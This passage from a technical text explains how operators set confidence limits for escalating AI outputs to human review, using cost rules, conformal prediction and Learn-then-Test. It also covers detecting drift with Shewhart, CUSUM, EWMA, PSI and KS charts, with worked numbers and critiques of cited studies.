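Tuning the limit directly on past costs requires no calibration, but it works poorly when errors are rare and expensive, because the result then depends on a few cases. When an error cost as much as 100 reviews, the tuned limit cost 0.90 per request for a version of Laya trained further on this task, compared with 0.59 for the formula's limit. Another common choice is the limit with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of released outputs that are correct with the share of correct outputs that are released, but doesn't include costs. For Jev, this limit released answers to 97% of requests, including 39 wrong answers.

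### When the model itself decides whether to escalate

In many systems, no software applies a limit, and the language model decides whether to act or escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested what limit eight models follow in practice. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user preferred. Each prompt also gave a simple statistical rule and its accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

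The researchers ran 250 scenarios per condition and fitted a line to each model's escalation rate at different accuracies. They took the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time as its implicit limit. Under the cost rule, that limit is justified if an error costs 1 / (1 − limit) times as much as a review.

| Model | Implicit limit | Cost of an error that would justify it, in reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
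| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The prompts gave no costs, so none of these limits is wrong in itself. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would have changed the limit from 91% to 53% without deciding to. A model's size did not predict its limit. The figures are rough, because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. A limit above 100% means only that the fitted line stayed above one half. All eight models are behind the best available in late 2026.

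When the prompt omitted the models' accuracy, their escalation rates implied that they overestimated it in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that an error was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the best confidence limit. This information raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of right choices only from 62% to 64%. Extended reasoning alone left the share at 62%, but combining it with the information raised the share to 79%. For GPT-5-mini, the combination raised the share from 65% to 87%. The runs with extended reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition.

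Training worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result exceeds 1. The model chose correctly in 98 to 100% of cases, even on the film task, which was not in the training examples. When the researchers removed the accuracy from the prompt, the model used a made-up figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of 4 it was right only 48 to 68% of the time. It had therefore learned the arithmetic of the cost rule, which a line of ordinary software can also do, but not the harder task of estimating its own accuracy.

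### A cost rule in content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) applied costs to moderation, where a language model judges whether content breaks a policy. They trained a small linear model to predict whether each judgement was correct, using the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it had reported too little evidence or an unclear policy. They tested nine language models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, and seven of them on 1,680 English texts. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, the predictor's AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single measure of uncertainty. The gains on videos were smaller, and some models had none.

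The cost of a review was based on reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error on the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $38 with 148 escalations, compared with $132 and 331 escalations for the best single measure and $127 for releasing everything.

These savings are overstated because the cost formula credits each caught error twice. It counts only the cost of errors that get through, then also subtracts the cost of those reviewers caught. If each caught error is credited once, the published figures imply a cost of about $123 for the predictor and $219 for the single measure. The predictor still costs much less than the single measure, but it saves only about 3% compared with having no reviewers. For the other six models on the texts, and for all nine on the videos,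 releasing everything without review would have cost about the same or less.

The cost rule explains why. If a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, the limit is 0.36, so review is worthwhile only for judgements that are at least 64% likely to be wrong. For GPT-4o-mini, about 100 of the 148 escalated judgements were wrong, or 68%, just above the 64% needed. Bachar and colleagues instead tried limits between 0.35 and 0.70 and found that the best were near 0.5. Crediting caught errors twice makes review look more worthwhile than it is, which favours a higher limit.

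The result also depends heavily on what counts as a cost. The figure counts the company's loss of customers but leaves out harm to the people who see the content. If including that harm made an error as costly as ten reviews, the limit would be 0.90 and far more outputs would be worth escalating.

### Fitting the limit to the reviewers available

When the number of reviewers is fixed, the operator can use a risk-coverage curve to make the best use of them. Coverage is the share of outputs released, and risk is the error rate among those released. To draw the curve, the operator sorts a sample of outputs already marked right or wrong from the highest score to the lowest, then finds how many pass each possible limit and what share of those are wrong.

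Jev's results on the 1,000 Portuguese requests give these points on the curve:

| Share released | Wrong answers released | Error rate among released | Extra reviews per extra error avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 53 | 5.3% | |
| 90% | 21 | 2.3% | 3 |
| 82% | 6 | 0.7% | 5 |
| 73% | 4 | 0.5% | 46 |

If reviewers can handle a tenth of the requests, the operator sets the limit so that a tenth of the requests score below it, and can expect an error rate of about 2.3%. The score can be miscalibrated as long as it discriminates well, because only the order of the outputs matters.

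The last column shows whether more reviewers would be worth paying for. With a 2-dollar review and a 40-dollar error, an operator should be willing to pay for up to 20 reviews to avoid one error. That justifies reviewing about 18% of the requests but not 27%, because each further error avoided would take 46 reviews. (Going beyond 27% is impossible in any case, short of reviewing everything, because the remaining requests all have a score of exactly 1.00.)

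When questions are harder, more outputs fall below a limit chosen this way, so reviewers have more work. The operator can recalculate the limit every day so that a tenth of outputs always go to review, but then the error rate among released outputs rises on difficult days.

### Why a good result on past data is not a guarantee

Suppose an operator wants at most 1% of released outputs to be wrong. The operator could mark a sample of outputs as right or wrong and choose the lowest confidence limit at which no more than 1% of those released are wrong. The true error rate at that limit tends to be close to 1%, and the chance that it is above 1% is often near one half. This is because the error rate in a sample can be higher or lower than the true rate, and the method leaves no margin for the difference.

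Several statistical methods allow for this uncertainty. They all use calibration cases, which are marked outputs set aside for choosing the limit. They also assume that the calibration cases and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that the cases were equally likely to arrive in any order.

#### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works as follows:

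1. For each of n calibration cases, calculate how badly the correct answer fits, for example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
2. Sort these values and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 99 cases this is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new case, include every answer whose value is no larger than that one.

The new case's value is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the 99 old values, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

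An operator might release an output if its set contains a single answer and escalate the rest. But the 90% guarantee applies to all cases together. Suppose 500 of 1,000 cases have a single answer, and all 100 sets that miss the correct answer are among them. The guarantee still holds, but 20% of the released answers are wrong.

The sets can also be too large to use. Brom and Weigang tested them on predicting a fact-checker's ratings of political claims, which had six levels. The sets contained the right rating about 90% of the time, as intended, but included around four of the six ratings.

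#### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to other kinds of loss. The operator defines a loss for each case, with a maximum of B, and chooses the lowest limit λ for which

[n / (n + 1)] × (average loss at λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The second term is what the next case would add if it had the worst possible loss. For example, the loss might be 1 for an output that is both released and wrong, and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration cases and α = 1%, the operator then needs the lowest limit at which no more than nine of those cases are both released and wrong.

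The proof requires that raising the limit never increases the loss, which holds here because a higher limit can only turn releases into escalations. But this loss measures wrong releases as a share of all outputs, so the error rate among released outputs can be higher. If only 200 of the 999 cases are released, nine errors are 4.5% of those released.

The error rate among released outputs does not meet the condition, because raising the limit also removes correct outputs and so can increase the rate. A limit of 0.80 might release 100 outputs with 4 errors (4%), and a limit of 0.90 might release 50 of them with 3 errors (6%). Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their procedure may miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can rise in this way.

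#### Learn-then-Test

A method that does control this error rate comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. It treats each possible limit as a hypothesis to test:

1. Before looking at the calibration cases, list the candidate limits and choose a target error rate α and an acceptable chance of failure δ, such as 5%.
2. Starting with the highest limit, count the released calibration cases, n, and the errors among them, k.
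3. Calculate the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n cases if the true error rate were α. If this is at most δ, the limit passes.
4. Move to the next lower limit and repeat. Stop at the first failure and use the last limit that passed.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among released outputs is then no higher than α. Testing many limits usually increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. This procedure can select a bad limit only if the first bad one it reaches passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

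The method needs a lot of data. If none of n released calibration cases is wrong, the probability in step 3 for a target of 1% is 0.99^n. This falls below 5% when n reaches 299, so an operator needs 299 released cases without an error to claim an error rate under 1% with 95% confidence. One error raises the number to 473, and two raise it to 628. For a target of 0.1%, the operator needs 2,995 cases even if none is wrong. Only released cases count, so if the limit releases 60% of outputs, the operator must mark about 500 outputs to get 299 released cases.

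A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 cases. It would probably pass with a larger sample.

### How the guarantees perform

Brom and Weigang compared the obvious method with Learn-then-Test in 190 evaluations across different models, languages, subjects and targets. In each, they treated a set of marked cases as the whole population, drew thousands of calibration samples from it, and counted how often the chosen limit missed its accuracy target. In 147 of the 190 evaluations, the obvious method missed the target in significantly more than 5% of samples. Learn-then-Test stayed within 5% in all 190.

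| Model | Samples that missed the target, obvious method | Released per 1,000 | Samples that missed the target, Learn-then-Test | Released per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 29% | 659 | 1.2% | 478 |
| Laya, original | 48% | 277 | 1.0% | 89 |
| Laya, trained on the task | 32% | 737 | 1.7% | 652 |

Learn-then-Test requires extra review, most of all for the weakest model. With 250 calibration cases and a target of 99% accuracy, it released no outputs, as expected from the sample-size calculation. The obvious method still chose a limit and missed the target in at least half of the trials. Jev was right on only 9 of the 20 political claims where it was most confident, so no method could have found a limit that isolated a group with 90% accuracy.

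Some newer methods release more outputs but give a weaker guarantee. The guarantee of conformal risk control holds on average over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so an unlucky calibration sample may give a limit that is too low. *LEC* (2025) extends this average guarantee to the error rate among released outputs by requiring the average number of released errors to be at most α times the average number of releases. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) offers a simpler procedure, but its theory applies only as the calibration sample becomes very large.

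Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead adds a correction that depends on how much the chosen limit changes when one calibration case is removed. On a photo classification task with 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90% accuracy, the correction was only 0.006. It raised accuracy from just under 90% to just over 90%, while Learn-then-Test released fewer predictions. Angelopoulos estimated the correction by resampling the data, and no proof yet covers that step. An average guarantee may suit a company that sets hundreds of limits, but a hospital that sets one limit for one system has more reason to want Learn-then-Test, because it must use whatever limit its single sample produces.

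### Individual cases, new data and subgroups

All these guarantees apply to groups of outputs. Jev gave 728 answers a probability of 1.00, and four of them were wrong, but the score did not distinguish those four from the rest. Brom and Weigang also searched for typos that would change the decisions of the Laya model trained on the task. A single typo changed the decision in 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. Before the typos, the typical overturned decision had a probability of 0.9999.

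A more serious problem for operators is that new data rarely match the calibration data exactly. Brom and Weigang chose a limit for Jev on English requests, with a target of 95% accuracy. That limit met the target in only 8 of 51 other language versions of the same requests. Jev's calibration error stayed low in every language, but its accuracy on released English requests was 96.2%, only 1.2 points above the target, and accuracy fell by more than that in most other languages. A mixture of typos, missing punctuation and other noise also lowered Jev's accuracy in English from 96.1% to 94.8%, and limits chosen on clean text then missed the target in 75% of samples.

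Even data from the same source can differ enough to make a confidence limit miss its target. The Laya model trained on the task was right on 97.5% of the original requests and 96.5% of a fresh set from the same collection. On the fresh set, limits from Learn-then-Test missed a 99% target in 30% of samples, although the method is supposed to miss it at most 5% of the time.

An overall guarantee can also be met while one group has a high error rate. If 90% of released outputs are routine with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other 10% have an error rate of 5.5%, the overall rate is exactly 1%. This meets a 1% limit, even though people in the smaller group face an error rate 11 times as high.

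Operators can respond by choosing a separate limit for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) develops this approach for models that may decline to answer. Separate limits require more data. With a 1% target, ten groups need at least 299 error-free released cases each. Brom and Weigang tried separate limits for 59 user intentions, with about 17 calibration cases for each. The obvious method missed a 99% target in 34 to 85% of trials, and a more cautious method released nothing. Separate limits for each language worked better. With Learn-then-Test, the original Laya model met a 95% target in 35 of 51 languages, but it typically released only 45 requests in 1,000.

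Pooling the groups requires less data, but the result is weaker because removing the average bias in each group does not ensure a low error rate among the predictions that an operator acts on. Angelopoulos used one regression to correct predictions of reoffending for overlapping groups defined by race and sex. With 1,000 records, it removed nearly all the average bias in each group.

If the mix of cases has changed in a known way, the operator can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. The original paper on conformal risk control includes an extension of this kind, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) develops the idea further. Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration cases are routine and 100 are difficult, but half of the new cases are difficult. Each difficult case then counts nine times as much as a routine one. The weighted sample is only about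 as informative as 360 equally weighted cases, because half the total weight falls on the 100 difficult ones. Reweighting also assumes that the system handles each kind of case as well as before, so it would not help the support assistant whose source document gives an old refund period.

The remaining option is to keep collecting marked outputs and choose the limit again at regular intervals. Brom and Weigang simulated streams of requests in which new topics appeared or the meanings of some categories changed. A fixed model with a fixed limit fell short of 95% accuracy in about 95% of the periods after the change. Applying Learn-then-Test again every 500 requests cut this to 37% for new topics, with people checking 302 of every 1,000 requests, and to 21% for changed meanings, with people checking 572.

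## Setting the normal range for a stream of outputs

A confidence limit works only as long as new outputs resemble the ones the operator tested it on. A band, or normal range, for a statistic of the outputs can warn the operator when new outputs no longer resemble the tested ones. The right width for the band depends on how much the statistic varies by chance and how often the operator can accept a false alarm.

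### A chart for the daily share

Shewhart's chart has the simplest band. According to NCSS's *P Charts*, a manual for statistical software, operators typically take an initial series of samples, estimate the normal share from them, and calculate the edges of the band from that estimate. If the normal share is p and the system produces n outputs a day, chance variation gives the daily share a standard deviation (SD) of

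SD = √[p × (1 − p) / n]

and the band runs from p − 3 SD to p + 3 SD.

The support assistant gives 2,000 answers a day, and 4% of them normally score below its confidence limit. The SD of this daily share is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,000) = 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points, so a band of three SDs on either side of 4% runs from about 2.7% to 5.3%, or 54 to 106 answers a day. If the daily share follows a normal distribution and nothing has changed, it falls outside this band on 0.27% of days, which makes the average run length 1 / 0.0027, or about 370 days. Exact binomial probabilities give about 390 days, with almost three quarters of the false alarms on the high side because the distribution of counts has a longer tail there.

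Three SDs is a convention. A band of two SDs would detect a rise from 4% to 4.5% after about 5 days on average instead of 25, but it would also give a false alarm about every 22 days.

The formula works less well for small counts. Suppose a smaller shop's assistant gives 200 answers a day, and eight normally score below the limit. The lower edge of the band is then below zero, so no drop in the count can trigger an alert. False alarms for high counts come about every 330 days instead of the expected 740. *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, the documentation for another charting program, describes an alternative called probability limits. The operator chooses an acceptable chance of a false alarm, and the program finds the counts that match it. For the smaller shop, a day with no low scores would happen by chance only about once in 3,500 days, so a count of zero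 could reasonably trigger an alert.

### Adding up small changes

A rise from 4% to 4.5% means ten more low-scoring answers a day. This raises the expected count to 90, which is well inside the band, and the daily count exceeds the upper limit of 106 only about 4% of the time. Shewhart's chart uses only the latest day's count, so it takes about 25 days on average to give an alert. Two other charts also use counts from earlier days.

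The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is a running average in which older days count for less. Roberts introduced it in 1959, according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. If x is today's count, the chart updates its average z by

z today = λ × x + (1 − λ) × z yesterday

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, today's count has a weight of 0.2, yesterday's 0.16 and the day before's 0.128. Averaging cancels much of the daily variation, so the band can be narrower. Once the chart has run for a while, its edges are at

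normal count ± L × SD of the daily count × √[λ / (2 − λ)]

where L sets the width. The SD of the assistant's daily count is 8.8 answers. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the band for the average runs from about 71.4 to 88.6, or 8.6 answers on either side of 80 instead of 26.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is the test that Page published in 1954. It accumulates the excess over a reference value:

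S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − reference value)

The reference value is usually halfway between the normal level and the level the operator wants to detect, so for a rise from 80 to 90 it is 85. On normal days the count is usually below 85, so the sum S keeps returning to zero. After a rise to 90, S grows by five a day on average. The chart gives an alert when S exceeds a threshold H, here 37. A second sum, max(0, yesterday's value + 75 − x), detects low counts in the same way.

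Suppose the counts on seven successive days are as follows, starting from S = 0 and z = 80:

| Day | Low-scoring answers | CUSUM (alert above 37) | EWMA (alert above 88.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88 | 3 | 81.6 |
| 2 | 93 | 11 | 83.9 |
| 3 | 79 | 5 | 82.9 |
| 4 | 95 | 15 | 85.3 |
| 5 | 97 | 27 | 87.7 |
| 6 | 90 | 32 | 88.1 |
| 7 | 92 | 39 | 88.9 |

Every count is inside Shewhart's band, but both other charts give an alert on day 7. The CUSUM also helps staff look for the cause. The day its sum last left zero suggests when the change began, and the average count since then, about 91 here, estimates the new level.

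With H at 37, the upper CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 740 days, as often as the upper edge of Shewhart's chart does. After the share of low-scoring answers rises to 4.5%, the CUSUM takes about 8 days on average to give an alert, compared with 25 for Shewhart's chart, so the assistant produces about 80 extra low-scoring answers before the alert instead of 250.

The CUSUM does not have this advantage for large changes. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives average run lengths for standard versions of the three charts with edges on both sides. Translated to the assistant's daily share, they are:

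| True share below the limit | Shift in SDs | Days to alert, Shewhart | Days to alert, CUSUM | Days to alert, EWMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0% (no change) | 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 4.2% | 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 4.4% | 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 4.9% | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 5.3% | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

(The table assumes that the SD stays the same after the shift. For a share it grows slightly, so the real figures for Shewhart's chart are a little shorter.)

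Engineers often run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together for this reason. They also commonly add rules to the Shewhart chart, such as an alert after seven days in a row above the average. These rules catch small shifts sooner but cause many more false alarms. They also do not suit an EWMA, as Montana State University points out, because successive averages share most of their data and tend to stay on the same side of the overall average.

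A team that wants to know quickly whether a problem persists after a repair can restart the CUSUM at H / 2 instead of zero. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this shortens the average time to detect a shift of one SD from 10.4 to 6.35 observations, while the average number of observations before a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

### Comparing whole distributions

The share of answers below the limit can stay at 4% while the other scores change. To detect this, an operator can compare the whole distribution of recent scores with the baseline. The population stability index, or PSI, does so by sorting the scores into bins and adding up

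PSI = Σ (recent share − baseline share) × ln(recent share / baseline share)

Each term is zero if the bin's share is unchanged and positive otherwise.

| Score | Baseline | This week | Contribution to PSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.6 | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 16% | 28% | 0.067 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% | 40% | 0.029 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 50% | 28% | 0.128 |

The PSI is 0.22. Many answers have moved from the top bin to the middle ones, but if the assistant's limit is 0.6, a chart of the answers below that limit shows nothing unusual.

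Banks use the PSI because a borrower's default may take a year to appear, while a change in the applicants is visible at once. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means the population is stable and a value above 0.25 means it has changed substantially. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, note that such rules are hard to justify statistically. They also note that the index can't distinguish a change in the applicants from a change in how the bank measures them. If a new lender makes an enquiry about everyone in the market, a scorecard that counts recent enquiries as a danger sign will rate everyone as riskier. Similarly, an update to the assistant's model can shift its scores even though customers ask the same questions as before.

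The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, or KS test, needs no bins. For every possible score, it compares the share of recent answers at or below that score with the share in the baseline, and takes the largest gap, D. In the example, 50% of baseline answers and 72% of recent ones score below 0.9, so D is at least 0.22. With n recent answers and m baseline answers, the test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time if the operator sends an alert whenever

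D > 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

For one day of 2,000 answers and a baseline of 60,000, the cut-off is 0.031. The formula assumes that nearly every answer has a different score. A model's stated confidence often takes only a few values, which makes the test less sensitive, so the PSI is then the more natural choice.

The KS test's cut-off shrinks as the samples grow. With 200,000 answers a day and six million in the baseline, it is about 0.003, so the test will flag differences too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore suggest measures of how large a change is, including the overlap between the two distributions. For binned scores, the overlap is calculated by taking the smaller of the two shares in each bin and adding them up. In the example it is 78%, which is easier to explain to a manager than a PSI of 0.22.

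### Why a PSI of 0.2 has no fixed meaning

A fixed PSI cut-off has the opposite problem, because the index is never exactly zero in practice. Two samples from the same population differ by chance, and each difference adds to the total. When the shares are close, ln(recent / baseline) is approximately (recent − baseline) / baseline, so

PSI ≈ Σ (recent share − baseline share)² / baseline share

If nothing has changed and a bin's true share is q, the average squared difference is q × (1 − q) × (1/n + 1/m). Dividing by q leaves (1 − q) × (1/n + 1/m). The values of q add up to 1, so summing over B bins gives

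average PSI without drift ≈ (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins and a very large baseline, the average is about 0.18 for a batch of 50 outputs and 0.0045 for a batch of 2,000. A cut-off of 0.2 is therefore slightly above the average for the small batch but more than 40 times the average for the large one.

*Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses a more exact result to set alerts. If nothing has changed, the PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, so an operator can choose a false-alarm rate and calculate the cut-off. For ten bins, a baseline of 60,000 and one false alarm in 1,000 checks, the cut-off is 0.56 for a batch of 50 and 0.014 for a batch of 2,000. As with the KS test, a large batch makes unimportant differences statistically significant, so it makes sense to alert only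 if the change also exceeds some minimum size.

### An experiment on false alarms

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured how often such methods give false alarms in daily use. The experiment used about 30,000 census records with 14 features, such as age and country of birth. On each of 30 simulated days, a program compared a random batch of these records with the full set. Nothing had changed, so every alert was false. Singh repeated each test five times. The PSI used ten bins and a cut-off of 0.2.

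The last column below gives the results. The column before it gives the chi-square approximation's predictions, assuming the 14 features are independent and an alert on any one of them counts.

| Batch size | Average PSI without drift | Predicted days with an alert, of 30 | Days with an alert in the experiment, of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.18 | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 6.8 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
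| 200 | 0.045 | about 0 | 1.6 |

The approximation correctly predicts constant alerts at 50 records, but false alarms fell much more slowly than it implies as batches grew, probably because of rare values. For example, a bin might hold 3% of the baseline and none of today's batch. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so software usually replaces the zero with a tiny share. If that share is 0.01%, the bin adds 0.17 to the PSI, almost the whole cut-off. In a batch of 100, such a bin is empty about 5% of the time. Merging rare values into larger bins would prevent most of these alerts.

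Singh advises using the PSI only with batches of more than about 200. That minimum is sensible for this setup, but the right one depends on the bins and features. With 20 bins instead of 10, the batch would need to be about twice as large to keep the average PSI the same.

The KS test gave an alert on at most 0.4 of the 30 days at every batch size. In a second test, Singh gradually raised the ages in the data. At an increase of 5 years, the PSI detected the drift on 40% of the affected days and the KS test on 30%. At 20 years, the figures were 84% and 90%. A third method, maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the features at once, never detected the change with its default settings. A low false-alarm count is therefore little evidence that a detector works unless it can also find real changes.

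Some of Singh's other conclusions are doubtful. Checking 14 features creates 14 chances of a false alarm, and a Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the permitted rate by 14. Singh concludes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables show identical counts with and without it for all three methods and every batch size. The paper also gives the corrected rate as about 0.007, although 0.05 / 14 is about 0.0036. At a 5% rate, 14 independent tests should have produced an alert on about 15 of the 30 days, far more than the KS test did. These figures would make sense if the software had applied a correction in both cases. The experiment can't show the correction's benefits or drawbacks, but the PSI results don't depend on it.

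Random batches from a fixed set of records are also easier to monitor than real traffic, because they have no weekend surges or runs of questions from a single customer, and their baseline matches the new data perfectly.

### Baselines that are too short

The calculations for the assistant's chart assumed that the normal share was exactly 4%. In practice the operator estimates this share, and any error in the estimate carries over to the band.

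If the true share is 4%, a baseline of five days, or 10,000 answers, gives an estimate of 3.8% or lower about one time in six by chance alone. An estimate of 3.8% lowers the upper edge of Shewhart's band from 5.3% to 5.1%, and false alarms on the high side come about every 150 days instead of every 740. The effect on the CUSUM is larger because it adds the same error every day. Its reference value falls from 85 to 81, and false alarms come roughly every 50 days. An estimate that is too high makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. With an estimate of 4.2%, Shewhart's chart takes about 83 days to detect a true share of 4.5%, instead of 25.

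For other statistics, such as an average score, the operator also has to estimate the SD. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* simulated a standard estimate of the SD from 25 small samples. The estimate was too low half the time, and more than 10% too low in 10% of cases. An SD that is 10% too low cuts the average run length of Shewhart's chart from 370 to 144.

Average results can hide this problem. According to *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026), estimating a band can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length increases. Suppose half of all baselines lead to a false alarm every 100 days and the other half to one every 900 days. The average is 500 days, which looks better than the planned 370, but half the operators get false alarms nearly four times as often as planned.

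An operator has only one baseline, so Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, aim for a band that is wide enough in most cases instead of on average. Their method treats the baseline as the whole population and draws many artificial baselines from it. For each, it calculates how wide the band must be to reach the desired run length. The operator then uses a width sufficient in, say, 90% of the draws. In the textbook chapter's example, with a baseline of 100 observations, this raised the EWMA's L from 2.938 to 3.384. The wider band slows detection only slightly.

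The amount of baseline data needed depends on the statistic. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) studied a chart for short production runs that was designed to have an average run length of 30. With 25 baseline samples, the actual average ranged from about 24 to 31, and the paper recommends at least 100 samples. Counts of rare events, which are usually zero, need far more data. *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) found that even 5,000 baseline observations might not be enough for a Shewhart chart of such counts to behave as designed. An operator who counted reports of dangerous advice once a day would need almost 14 years to collect that many. The paper therefore also gives adjusted limit widths for smaller baselines.

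A longer baseline is more likely to include a problem. If the share was 12% on three of 30 baseline days and 4% on the rest, the average is 4.8% and the band runs from 3.4% to 6.2%. A real rise from 4% to 5.5% would usually go unnoticed, and about one ordinary day in 14 would trigger an alert for being too low. Operators should plot the baseline days first, remove those with a known fault, and recalculate the band.

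### Weekly cycles and clustered users

Even a long and clean baseline gives the wrong band if ordinary days differ. Suppose 3.6% of the assistant's answers score below the limit on weekdays and 5% at weekends, when customers ask different questions. The average over the week is still 4%, so the formula gives the same band of 2.7% to 5.3%. About one weekend day in four will exceed 5.3% by chance, so staff will get a false alarm roughly every two weeks.

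The operator could calculate the SD from the actual differences between days. This widens the band to about 1.7% to 6.3% and stops the weekend alerts, but it hides most real faults. It is better to compare each day with the same day in earlier weeks, or to have separate bands for weekdays and weekends, although each band then has less baseline data.

Users can also make the formula's SD too small. Charts for a share usually assume that items are independent, as Reynolds writes in a paper on monitoring proportions, and the formula depends on that assumption. Customers often ask several related questions, and if the assistant has trouble with one, it will probably have trouble with the others. With an average of m questions per customer and a correlation r between answers to the same customer, the variance is larger by a factor of about

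1 + (m − 1) × r

If m is 5 and r is 0.25, the variance doubles, so the SD rises by 41%. The edges of the normal range, meant to be three SDs from the average, are then only 2.1 SDs away, and false alarms come about once a month instead of once a year. One business customer who sends hundreds of similar questions through a script can have an even larger effect on a single day. Counting customers with at least one low-scoring answer, rather than counting low-scoring answers, removes much of the problem.

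The formula's band can be too narrow when volume is high. At 200,000 answers a day, it runs only from 3.87% to 4.13%. If the true share varies from day to day with an SD of just 0.2 points, for harmless reasons, about half of all days will fall outside the band. The operator then has to measure the day-to-day variation directly, because the formula covers only the chance variation within a day.

### Fixed and moving baselines

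A static baseline stays the same until somebody replaces it. An adaptive baseline moves with the data, for example by always covering the last 30 days. Adaptive baselines need less maintenance and adjust automatically to growth or new products, but they also adjust to faults.

Suppose the share of low-scoring answers rises by 0.01 points a day, from 4% to 5% over 100 days. Each day's share is on average only 0.16 points above the mean of the previous 30 days, about a third of an SD. Shewhart's chart with this adaptive baseline would give a high-side alert about once every 250 days, which staff could easily take for an ordinary false alarm. A chart with a static baseline would give an alert on about one day in four by day 100. An adaptive baseline detects a sudden jump, but after 30 days the new level becomes the normal one and the alerts stop, even if nobody has fixed the problem.

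Two studies of hidden changes in language models illustrate this choice. Companies that reach a model through a provider's interface depend on the provider not to change it, because a change can invalidate their confidence limits. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These values vary slightly even when the model stays the same, because they also depend on the hardware and on the other requests the server is processing.

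The test compares two neighbouring windows of 24 responses. For each token, it takes the average log probability in each window and finds the difference. The test statistic is the mean size of these differences. The researchers counted a change only if it met two conditions:

- The statistic was at least 12 SDs above its running mean, with both the mean and the SD calculated over 100 recent values.
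- It was also above 1.0, which means that the typical token had become about 2.7 times more or less probable.

The first condition prevents false alarms on endpoints that vary a lot, and the second filters out tiny shifts on very stable ones. Twelve SDs is an unusually wide margin. But with hourly checks of 189 endpoints, an upper edge at three SDs would give about six false alarms a day even if the statistic were normally distributed. Successive values also share nearly all their data, so the SD of 100 of them is a rough estimate. (Other tests can keep false alarms below a set rate however often an operator checks.)

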